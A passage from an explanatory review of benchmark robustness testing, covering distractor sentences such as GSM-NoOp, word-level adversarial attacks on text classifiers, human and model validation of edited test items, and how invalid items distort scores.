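Training on the added sentences helped less than it first seemed to. One retrained system scored 70.4 on AddSent, up from 34.8. When Jia and Liang changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, the same system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. A high score on a test set whose added sentences follow a fixed format may therefore reflect familiarity with that format.

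### Additions with no content

AddSent is unsuitable for sentence-pair tasks such as MNLI because a new factual statement could change whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) instead added statements that are always true. These leave the correct label unchanged, because "p and true" is logically equivalent to p.

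Naik and colleagues made one test by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair, and another by adding "and false is not true". For a third, they added "and true is true" five times after the first sentence. The best of six systems fell from 74.2% to 47.2%, 39.5% and 48.2% on these tests, where guessing would score 33%. It had the lowest score of the six on the first two. But the researchers had studied that system's mistakes when deciding what to test, so the comparison probably puts it at a disadvantage.

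Naik and colleagues worried that such odd sentences might confuse people too, so they asked three annotators to label some of the pairs. The annotators' labels matched the key for 91% of the pairs with one "and true is true" and 85% of those with five. The researchers considered this similar to the agreement on the original benchmark.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that includes a test that adds a random web address or Twitter handle to tweets about airlines. This changed 7.4% to 24.8% of predictions about whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral, depending on the system. The test compares predictions before and after the edit, so it needs no answer key. Ribeiro and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to SQuAD paragraphs, and a system based on BERT failed 9.8% of the time. That is far below the failure rates with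 AddSent, but the system was also newer than those Jia and Liang tested.

The phrase "and true is true" is clearly not meant to change the answer, so a model that changes its answer when the phrase is added has made a mistake. But tests that add such phrases reveal little about how a model handles ordinary details that might seem relevant.

### Irrelevant details in arithmetic

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added ordinary details to 100 easy problems from GSM8K's training set. In one, Jeanne needs tickets for three fairground rides, and the added sentence says how far her neighbour travels to the bus station. Templates vary the topic, names and size of the number in the added sentences, producing 58,052 items. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the answers.

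The researchers tested two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family with several prompting methods. Of the problems each model solved without the extra sentence, it solved at most 18% consistently across all types of distractor. This standard is strict, because a model with a 98% chance of solving each of 40 versions would solve all 40 only 45% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The size of the number in the added sentence made little difference, but whether the sentence shared words with the original problem did matter.

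GSM-NoOp, from the paper that introduced GSM-Symbolic, uses details that seem more relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues named it for the clause they added to their templates, which was supposed to require no operation. The table shows accuracy with and without the clause.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
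| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The researchers took such errors as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

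### What a reader would infer

That conclusion depends on the added clauses being irrelevant, which varies among the published examples. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and some paper for $19. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. This is plainly a mistake, because the listed prices are current and the question is about the current total.

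In another example, the added detail is less clearly irrelevant. A café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3, and "we" buy ten of each. The question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Giving food away doesn't change what it cost, so the strict answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini calculated the difference for only the food left after the donation, 63 − 24 = $39.

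People usually add an "if" clause to a question because the answer depends on it. A reader who assumes that the donation matters will look for an amount that it changes, and the cost of the remaining food is an obvious candidate. The better answer is still $60, but $39 may reflect a guess about what the questioner meant.

According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists. One is to be relevant, and another is to give neither too little information nor too much. A listener who trusts the speaker will therefore try to find a use for every detail.

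A blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), applies this argument to the kiwis. In ordinary conversation, mentioning that five were small might suggest that they shouldn't count. School teaches people to suspect such questions, but a model may not treat the question as a test. When the blogger told ChatGPT that the question came from an intelligence test and might contain misleading information, it answered 190. The blogger tried this only once, without running the same question with no warning for comparison, and the warning gave away the trick. Better evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that telling a model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information consistently improved its performance.

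However, Grice's principle doesn't excuse every error. Even if the kiwis' size matters, subtracting the smaller ones requires a further assumption, such as that Oliver counts only full-sized fruit. People also often include unnecessary details. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* gives the example of saying "white bird" when "bird" would be enough, and argues that listeners don't always look for a hidden meaning. But an unnecessary adjective is easier to ignore than an extra number in a short arithmetic problem.

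Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight other GSM-NoOp problems with solutions that did not use the extra clause. If the models had only misunderstood the questioner's intentions, these examples should have helped. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But these are small models, so the result may not apply to GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues also found that an example with an irrelevant detail did help the models they tested.

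The argument is also weaker for reading tests. A Wikipedia paragraph usually contains many facts irrelevant to a given question, so readers have no reason to expect an added sentence to affect the answer. In a three-sentence arithmetic problem, they may reasonably expect every number to matter.

### The 2026 re-test

In March 2026, researchers ran a re-test to measure how much of the GSM-NoOp drop came from ambiguous clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the full set of items, so the researchers made new ones. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to add a plausible but irrelevant numerical statement to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which gave 945 usable items. GPT-5.5 then classified each addition as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant.

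The testers gave the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set, they found almost the same large drop as in the original paper. On the 117 audited items, scores fell by zero to two percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version dated from August 2024, so improvements in newer models cannot explain its result.

Some of the rejections were clearly correct. One rejected clause said that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed that they were worth two points instead of three, which changes the player's total and makes the original answer wrong. The clauses that passed include a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the buyer wants fewer, and a statement that four boys have sisters in the same group.

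The audited set has only 117 questions, so a 95% confidence interval around a score of 95% extends about four points either way. The interval would be wider if it accounted for items that share a template. The results therefore rule out a 30-point drop, but a drop of three or four points could easily go undetected.

Opus also audited the clauses and accepted 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Agreement between the two was poor, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), partly because GPT-5.5 was stricter. For a choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, those acceptance rates limit kappa to about 0.4, even if Opus accepts everything that GPT-5.5 does. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus accepted, so the main result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness.

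A more serious problem is that models judged whether the clauses were irrelevant. A model that wrongly treats a clause as relevant will probably reject it as an auditor and use it when solving the problem. Suppose people would consider 400 of the 945 clauses irrelevant, but models wrongly use 100 of them. If the auditor makes the same mistakes, it will reject those 100 and accept the other 300. The audited set will show no drop, even though models fail on a quarter of the valid items.

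Some of the decisions suggest this may have happened. GPT-5.5 accepted a clause about unpaid leave that a worker had taken in an earlier month, but rejected one about a product's sale price last month. The rest of each question may explain the difference, but the rejected clause resembles the one about last year's prices in Liam's problem, which has a clear answer that o1-preview got wrong. Asking people to solve the 828 rejected items would show how many were really ambiguous.

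The similar drop on the unaudited items is also weak evidence that the original set had the same faults, because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not explain how they wrote or checked their clauses, and two sets can produce the same drop for different reasons. The re-test does show that the size of the drop depends heavily on which clauses the test includes. GPT-4o's 32-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often it fails to ignore clearly irrelevant information.

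### How people and other models cope

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported no human scores for GSM-NoOp. The closest comparison is *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, in which Hickendorff (2021) gave 444 Dutch pupils problems with and without an irrelevant number. In one problem, 684 contestants start a cycling race and 248 drop out. Some pupils also read that the contestants came from 10 different countries.

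With the extra number, average scores fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on problems that needed one calculation, and from 35.6% to 32.2% on those that needed two. Neither the overall effect nor its variation between school years was statistically significant. But scores were lower with the extra number in all four year groups and for both kinds of problem, so a small effect seems likely.

These drops are much smaller than GPT-4o's, but the distractors were also easier to ignore. For example, pupils are unlikely to subtract ten countries from a number of cyclists. Hickendorff also suggests that Dutch pupils may be used to a wider variety of realistic problems than pupils elsewhere. A review, *Word problems*, reports that irrelevant information does make students less accurate, because they believe they should use every number.

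Tests on people also have to account for what the participants expect. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (2024), participants who didn't know their maths problems were faulty identified the faults only 21.33% of the time. Once people notice one trap, they start looking for others, so the human test in *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) gave each person only two problems. Someone who had just solved 50 GSM-NoOp items would probably ignore the sentence about small kiwis, but might not have ignored it on the first item.

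Other recent distractor sets still produce substantial drops, mostly in small models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length lost 14.2 to 19.9 points when distractors were added to Bangla arithmetic problems, and that one small model without such training fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most disruptive additions were quantities belonging to a person or thing related to the subject of the problem. These are also among the hardest to write without making the problem ambiguous.

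Larger models were also affected in *BanglaMATH* (2025), where the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell as the number of distractors increased. Each distractor contained one number and fitted naturally into the story, which may also have made it seem relevant. By contrast, in the 2026 tests of structured perturbations described earlier, distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini.

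Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated each problem from a graph that records how its quantities depend on one another, then added quantities that the answer does not depend on. The models they tested were still significantly affected, choosing wrong reasoning steps and making more arithmetic errors. These errors are stronger evidence of distraction than errors on problems where someone merely judged the added clauses to be irrelevant, although problems generated this way may not resemble ordinary ones.

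### Writing a valid distractor

A valid distractor leaves the seed answer as the only defensible one. The added text must not change any fact the answer depends on, and a reader who assumes the text is there for a reason should still reach the same answer.

Small changes in wording can make a doubtful item valid. The bakery problem could say that "we" buy ten loaves and ten muffins and plan to donate some of them, then ask how much more the café charges for the ten loaves than for the ten muffins. The donation would still tempt a careless solver, but it would no longer be a condition of the question, so $39 would be a wrong answer.

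The added sentence should also make sense alongside the rest of the problem. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24. The added sentence says that 20 years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. Jessica was four then, so he was 12, which means he was 14 when Claire was born. This doesn't affect the answer, but a careful reader might wonder whether they had misunderstood something.

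Even a well-written distractor needs testing on people who haven't seen the answer key. One group should solve a problem with the distractor and another group without it, so that nobody sees the same problem twice, and each person should see only a few distractors. If the distractor also sharply lowers people's scores, it may be ambiguous or may have made the problem harder. For models, a third version with a harmless addition of the same length would help separate the effect of the distractor's content from that of the extra text.

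## How people check that the original answer still holds

The most direct way to check whether an edit changed the answer is to have people answer the edited item and compare their answers with the seed item's answer key. Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2021 for Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE). The data in their paper's appendix do not support the much-quoted claim, which comes from the same paper, that about 90% of automatic attacks on text are invalid.

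### From attack to finished item

Wang and colleagues used five language tasks from GLUE, the seed benchmark. One is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, another whether two questions mean the same thing, and a third whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The other two, including MNLI, are to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each attacked item had to pass through four stages.

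1. A program such as TextFooler edits the item until an adversary model gets it wrong. There were three adversary models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models that answer jointly.
2. An automatic filter discards the item unless it also defeats the other two models.
3. A second filter discards the item if a word-level attack changed more than 15% of its words. For attacks that restructure sentences, the filter keeps the versions with the highest automatic similarity scores.
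4. Five crowdworkers label the edited item. It stays in the set only if at least four of them agree on a label and that label matches the seed key.

The crowdworkers first had to qualify by labelling 20 unedited items with at least 85% accuracy, and they saw the correct answer after each one. About 100 people tried to qualify for each task, and 70 passed for film reviews but only 33 for MNLI.

The people who passed still made mistakes on another 100 unedited items, with individual accuracy ranging from 80.4% on MNLI to 89.2% on film reviews. The majority's label matched the key on 85% to 95% of items, depending on the task, so at least 5% to 15% of unedited items would have failed the fourth stage.

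Wang and colleagues did not apply these checks to 1,760 of the 4,978 items in the finished test set, more than a third. Some of these items had added distractors, and the others were written by people or built from handmade templates. Wang and colleagues considered the distractors valid by definition and relied on earlier checks for the other exempt items. But the distractors include phrases such as "and true is true", and Naik and colleagues' annotators did not always give items with such phrases the label in the answer key.

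### Where the 90% comes from

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the attacks either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The figure corresponds to what they call the filter rate:

filter rate = 1 − (attack success rate after all four stages) / (attack success rate before them)

The filter rate counts every item removed at any stage, including those no person saw. An item that BERT gets wrong but RoBERTa gets right raises the rate even if its answer key is correct.

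A table in the appendix gives the losses at each stage for five word-level attack methods. The breakdown below shows what happens to 1,000 successful attacks, averaged over the methods and tasks.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Did not defeat the other adversary models | 546 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 259 |
| Fewer than four crowdworkers agreed | 77 |
| At least four agreed on a different label | 46 |
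| Kept | 72 |

The automatic filters removed about 80% of the attacks. (The paper gives a range of 60% to 80% in its text, but the figures in its table range from 73% to 90%.) People checked the remaining 195 and rejected 123 (63%). They clearly preferred a different label for only 46, just under a quarter of the items they checked and less than 5% of all the attacks.

The 63% is not a good estimate for attacks in general either. Edits that change the answer tend to transfer, so the transfer filter probably raises the share of invalid items. The limit on edits would lower that share if heavier editing changed more answers, but a later study found only weak evidence that it does.

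Attacks with similar filter rates can also differ greatly in how many of their items people reject. TextBugger, which mostly misspells words, has an average filter rate of 90%, close to TextFooler's 94%. But people rejected only 37% of the TextBugger items they saw, compared with 66% for TextFooler. Readers can undo a misspelling more easily than a bad synonym. The other three attacks did slightly worse than TextFooler.

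### How many votes to require

A stricter voting rule removes more ambiguous items but also more good ones. The table shows how often an item would pass under each of three rules if five people judged it independently.

| Share of readers who would give the seed label | 3 of 5 needed | 4 of 5 needed | 5 of 5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (clear) | 97% | 84% | 44% |
| 50% (ambiguous) | 50% | 19% | 3% |
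| 20% (answer changed) | 6% | 1% | 0.03% |

Wang and colleagues' rule would reject about one clear item in six and accept almost one ambiguous item in five. If the attacks produced many more ambiguous items than clear ones, a substantial share of the finished set could still be ambiguous.

Researchers can't measure human accuracy on the finished set with the same votes they used to select its items. Wang and colleagues report accuracy of 85% to 92%, depending on the task, which they calculated by comparing one randomly chosen vote per item with the majority label. But every item they kept has at least four matching votes out of five, so this measure should be around 80% or higher even if the items are poor. Agreement scores have the same problem. On film reviews, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.52 after filtering, largely because the filter had removed the items on which people disagreed.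 A fair estimate would need annotators who had no part in choosing the items.

Some later test sets do not include a human check. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) points out that AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE, contains attacks that nobody filtered.

### Asking people about attacked reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a simpler test in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They applied nine word-level attacks to short reviews of films and businesses, and recruited 378 people to judge the results. Each person began with ten reviews, shown one at a time in random order. Five had been attacked and five were unedited, and no one saw two versions of the same review.

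People gave 71.86% of the attacked reviews the same label as the answer key. The researchers conclude that people would put the other 28.14% in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the key on 11.22% of the unedited reviews, so some of that 28.14% comes from ordinary error or mistakes in the key.

The unedited reviews make it possible to correct for this. Suppose a share f of the attacks reversed the sentiment, the rest left it alone, and people made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of text. Then

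0.8878 (1 − f) + 0.1122 f = 0.7186

which gives f ≈ 22%. But an attack can also leave a review so garbled that people have to guess. If all the faulty attacks were like this, the second term would be 0.5f, and f would be about 44%. The labels alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

People gave the original label to 55.4% of the reviews edited by BAE, which is little better than guessing between two labels, and to 85.9% of those edited by TextFooler. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate for unedited reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people gave the original label, which is a reason to doubt that AdvGLUE's 15% limit removed mainly invalid items.

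*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, by Mozes and colleagues (2021), tested whether people could write better attacks than programs. Forty-three crowdworkers changed individual words in 170 film reviews from IMDb, trying to make a classifier give the wrong answer without changing the meaning. After each attempt, they could see the classifier's prediction and which words affected it most. Four programs attacked the same reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of every version from 1 to 5.

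| Attack | Changed the classifier's prediction | Sentiment preserved when it did | Sentiment preserved when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | – |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one review) |

The crowdworkers preserved the sentiment less often than any of the programs, although they were told to preserve it. Seeing the classifier's prediction may have encouraged them to change the words that carried the opinion. For the crowdworkers and the two programs with enough failed attempts to compare, edits that changed the prediction were more likely to have changed the sentiment than edits that didn't. This fits the earlier argument that searching for failures favours invalid items.

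TextFooler's 93% is much higher than would be expected from the audits of its synonyms. The length of the reviews may explain part of this, because a bad substitution matters less when the rest of the text makes the opinion clear. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and people still gave the review the most negative rating possible.

The percentages may also be too high because of how Mozes and colleagues handled neutral ratings. They counted an average above 3 as positive and below 3 as negative, and excluded 80 texts that averaged exactly 3. If 80 out of 100 attacked reviews keep their sentiment, 10 reverse it and 10 average exactly 3, excluding the neutral ones gives a rate of 80/90, or 89%. But a review that readers can't place as positive or negative is an invalid test item, so the rate should be 80%.

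### What to ask and what to show

An edited text can sound unnatural and still keep its original answer. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people usually gave TextFooler's reviews the original label, but they suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of them, compared with 21.43% of the unedited reviews. Annotators who had to approve or reject each item as a whole might discard valid items for being awkward. Mozes and colleagues avoided this by using one group of raters for sentiment and another for naturalness.

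Some items that passed AdvGLUE's vote are very awkward. In one, "influenced" was changed to "infected", producing the question "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?" The task is to decide whether this means the same as a second question about who has had the greatest influence on your life, and the labeled answer is yes. Most people can probably guess what the writer meant, especially with the other question next to it.

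Asking reviewers whether an altered text means the same as the original is a stricter check than asking them for the answer. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), reviewers judged that only 11% of the attacks preserved the meaning, although the automatic similarity scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. According to the paper, changing one sentence often leaves most of a longer text's meaning intact. Many of the rejected texts may therefore still have had the right label.

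Annotators' judgements may also depend on whether they can see the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about grammar twice, first showing the attacked text alone and later showing it beside the original. When people saw the attacked texts alone, they noticed errors in 23.7% of BERT-Attack's, the lowest rate of the nine attacks. When they saw both versions and were asked whether the attack had added errors, they said it had in 55.4% of BERT-Attack's texts, the highest rate. The two tests used different questions and texts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but BERT-Attack's move from lowest to highest suggests that the two methods shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

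*Time to REFLECT* (2026) shows annotators both versions with the changes highlighted, the type of error the edit should introduce, and the measures of quality it should lower. They then mark the edit as valid, invalid or ambiguous. This is a good way to check whether an edit followed its instructions, and the third option lets annotators record doubts that a yes-or-no question would hide. But people who know what an edit is supposed to do may be too willing to agree that it did it. Having them answer the edited item before they see the original is a safer way to check whether the seed answer still holds.

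### Checking edits written by language models

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make small changes to items from four language tasks, such as replacing a word with a related one, adding a negation, or rewriting a sentence in Singaporean English. Each task had about 100 edited items for each type of change.

In the first of two checking stages, four crowdworkers decided whether each edit followed its instructions and still made sense. The researchers mixed in four control questions whose edits were of the wrong type, and removed any worker who approved more than one of them. Only people from Singapore judged the edits in Singaporean English.

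The share of edits that passed ranged from 50%, for replacing a simple word with one formed by adding a prefix or suffix, to 93%, for rewriting in a casual style. GPT-4o also often failed when it had to swap the grammatical roles of two people or things (59% passed) or use a compound word (61%). An edit that fails this stage can still have a correct answer key, since a model can fail to follow its instructions and still leave the answer unchanged.

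In the second stage, people labelled edited items from scratch, and the majority label became the new key. This was necessary because some types of edit often but not always change the answer. Adding a negation changed the label of 53% of the film-review items and 49% of the items that ask which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Assuming that the label always stayed the same, or that it always changed, would have produced a wrong key for about half of these items. Otmakhova and colleagues also compared each model's score on the edited items with its score on only the matching originals, so that discarding failed edits didn't affect the comparison.

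*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical argument. The edits added redundant steps, reordered the steps, or inserted phrases such as "clearly", and were meant to leave the argument's correctness unchanged. To check this, three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing reviewed a sample of 500 edited arguments without knowing the type of edit or the models' scores.

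| Edit | Final answer unchanged | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% |

A program that compared only the final answers would have missed about half of the faulty reorderings, because an argument can end with the right answer even when one of its steps relies on a result not yet derived. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. This measure is similar to Fleiss' kappa but also works when items have different numbers of ratings.

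Shihab and colleagues removed the arguments that reviewers had rejected, leaving a test set of 4,687, but reviewers never saw most of these. If the sample they checked is representative, about one in nine of the unreviewed reorderings is also invalid, and removing the invalid ones would require checking the rest of the set. If the sample was split evenly between the three edits, the one-in-nine estimate is based on about 167 reordered arguments and has a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 17%.

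### Language models as judges

Many researchers now have a language model judge all the edits and ask people to check only some of its decisions. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, each made up of a question and its paraphrase. They agreed that the meaning was the same in more than 95% of pairs for three of the four benchmarks, and in more than 92% for the fourth. The main results were similar when the researchers kept only paraphrases that several language models had accepted. Even so, up to 8% of the paraphrases for the fourth benchmark may have changed the meaning.

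Agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. If 3% of the edits are invalid, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 97% of the time without finding any invalid items. Romanou and colleagues report an agreement of 0.94 for Brittlebench, but this is hard to interpret because nearly all of their edits were valid. Kappa would be 0 for the judge that accepts everything, but it can also be low for two careful judges when invalid items are rare. If each judge rejects five of 100 edits and they have only one rejection in common, they agree on 92 edits, but kappa is only 0.16. It is more informative to report how many invalid items people found and how many of those the judge caught.

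Agreement between people is another standard. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether 150 edits had preserved the meaning. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The model could therefore replace either person without much loss of agreement. But the two people disagreed often enough that neither one's judgements are a reliable answer key.

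It also matters whether a judge is too strict, which discards good items, or too lenient, which leaves bad items in the test. *FaithformBench* (2026) contains edits meant to turn correct steps of mathematical reasoning into incorrect ones, and GPT-5.2 was a strict judge of them. People agreed with the model on 95.9% of 219 edits, and in seven of the nine disagreements it had rejected an edit that a person accepted. Older models tended to be lenient. In Chiang and Lee's *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), language models gave attacked news titles higher ratings than people did.

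Some audits use a model instead of people. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate about 50 edits of each of four types on a scale from 1 to 5. It counted a score of 2 or less as a failure and found no failures in three of the types. With only about 50 edits per type, the true failure rate for those three could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The cut-off can also let invalid items through, because a score of 3 means that part of the request has become ambiguous.

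A language model can also check an edit by answering the edited item. For *DecisionRobust* (2026), two models answered each edited item without seeing the key, and the item stayed only if both gave the expected answer. After further selection, GPT-5 compared the edited requests with the originals, and people made the final decision on every edited text. The answering step takes little effort and catches many edits that make an item unanswerable. But it can pass an invalid item if both models overlook the edit and give the old answer. It can also reject a valid item that is too hard for them, which makes the test easier. Human reviewers can catch the invalid items but can't recover the valid ones that were rejected. The researchers also plan to release the larger set from before the selection, which would let others examine the selection's effects.

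### How invalid items change a score

Let e be the share of invalid items in a derived set, and a be a model's accuracy on the valid ones. On the invalid items, let r be the share of its answers that match the outdated key. The valid items contribute (1 − e)a to the model's score and the invalid ones contribute er, so

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + er

Suppose 20% of the items are invalid (e = 0.2) and two models are both 90% accurate on the valid ones (a = 0.9). The first model usually changes its answer when an edit changes the correct one, so it matches the outdated key on only 10% of the invalid items. It scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The second model answers as if the items had not been edited and matches the outdated key on 90% of the invalid items, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90%.

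If every question has two possible answers and the edits changed which one is correct, correcting the answer key would swap these scores. The model that detects the edits would score 90%, and the one that does not would score 74%.

A smaller share of invalid items can still matter. With e = 0.05 and the same values of r, the first model would have to be about 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the second on the valid items to tie with it overall.

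The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy on the valid items:

a = (observed accuracy − er) / (1 − e)

People can estimate e, the share of invalid items, by labelling a random sample of the set. They can then estimate r, the rate at which a model's answers match the old key on invalid items, by checking its answers to the invalid items in that sample against the key. Both estimates are needed to work out the model's accuracy on the valid items. If a model scores 74% and 20% of the items are invalid, but r is unknown, its accuracy on the valid items could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%.

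The formula also shows why a stable average score is weak evidence that the original answers are still correct. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added a sentence on a related topic before each question and measured how much the models' answers changed. To check that the added sentences were neutral, they compared 26 models' accuracy on high-school statistics questions with and without the additions. The differences centred on zero, which the researchers took as evidence that the sentences did not systematically help or mislead the models.

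But if a model ignores every edit, r will be about the same as a, and its score will barely change however many items are invalid. A model that guesses among four options will score about 25% whether the answer key is right or wrong. Faults can also cancel out. If a tenth of the added sentences reveal the answer and raise accuracy on those questions from 60% to 90%, while another tenth are misleading and lower it to 30%, the average stays at 60%.

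Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't prove every added sentence is neutral. The examples they print look harmless. In one, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" comes before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Reading a sample of the added sentences would give better evidence of their neutrality than the models' average scores do.

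## Changing the numbers and recomputing the answer

Templates don't depend on the old answer still being correct, because a formula computes a new answer for every variant. But even if the formula is always right, the new questions can be harder than the original.

### How GSM-Symbolic makes its questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template. In one of them, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question asks how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. In the template, the numbers become variables:

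balls = total − blocks − animals − rings

Each variable has a range, and the template can add conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program filled in every template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100. Each set contains one question from each template.

A program also checked that no seed value remained in the template's text, that the seed values met the conditions, and that the formula produced the seed answer from them. The researchers then read ten random variants of each template. After testing all the models, they reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

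Together, these checks should catch most wrong formulas. Testing a formula only on the seed values is not enough, because a wrong formula can give the right answer by chance. In the duck question, adding the 16 eggs to the $2 price gives 18, which is also Janet's correct income in dollars. With the numbers 20, 5, 6 and 3, the wrong formula gives 23 and the right one gives 27, so someone who reads a few variants will probably notice the error. The last check is weaker, since it misses a wrong answer in the key if two of the 25 models give that same answer.

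A template also copies any ambiguity in its seed question. In a variant that Długosz and colleagues print, Liam hires a car from 3 PM to 9 PM and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs $13 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If each later hour costs twice as much as the first, he pays 13 + 4 × 26 = $117. If the price doubles every hour, he pays $403. Every variant with this wording has the same two readings, so one seed question can produce 50 ambiguous items.

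### Larger numbers

The toy template's formula is correct, but its ranges don't include the seed question. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed this out in their article for ICLR Blogposts.

| Quantity | Seed question | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Total toys | 62 | 100–500 |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 |

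No allowed choice of numbers can reproduce the original question, because its total and its answer are both too small. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so the answer is 90. A small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238, got −80 and concluded that the question contained an error.

To estimate the effect of larger numbers, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models simple additions such as 147 + 562 and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers grew. They then calculated each model's chance of getting three operations right with numbers from either the template's ranges or smaller ranges that include the seed values. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with the smaller ones. The difference is 4.5 points, compared with a 5.9-point drop in the model's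 score from the seed questions to GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chances with the two sets of ranges differed by only 0.8 points.

The Phi-3.5-mini estimate is rough. It covers only one template, and it implies that the model gets three small sums right only 86.6% of the time. Yet the model solved 88% of the seed questions, which usually take several calculations. It may add more reliably within a written solution than when asked only for a sum.

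Mirzadeh and colleagues say they kept the ranges close to the seed values but had to widen them slightly to get enough valid sets of values. They also checked the equations in Gemma2-9B-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. At those rates, a solution with four calculations has a 95.7% chance of containing no arithmetic errors on GSM8K and a 93.4% chance on GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic errors would therefore explain about 2.3 points of this model's 7.9-point drop.

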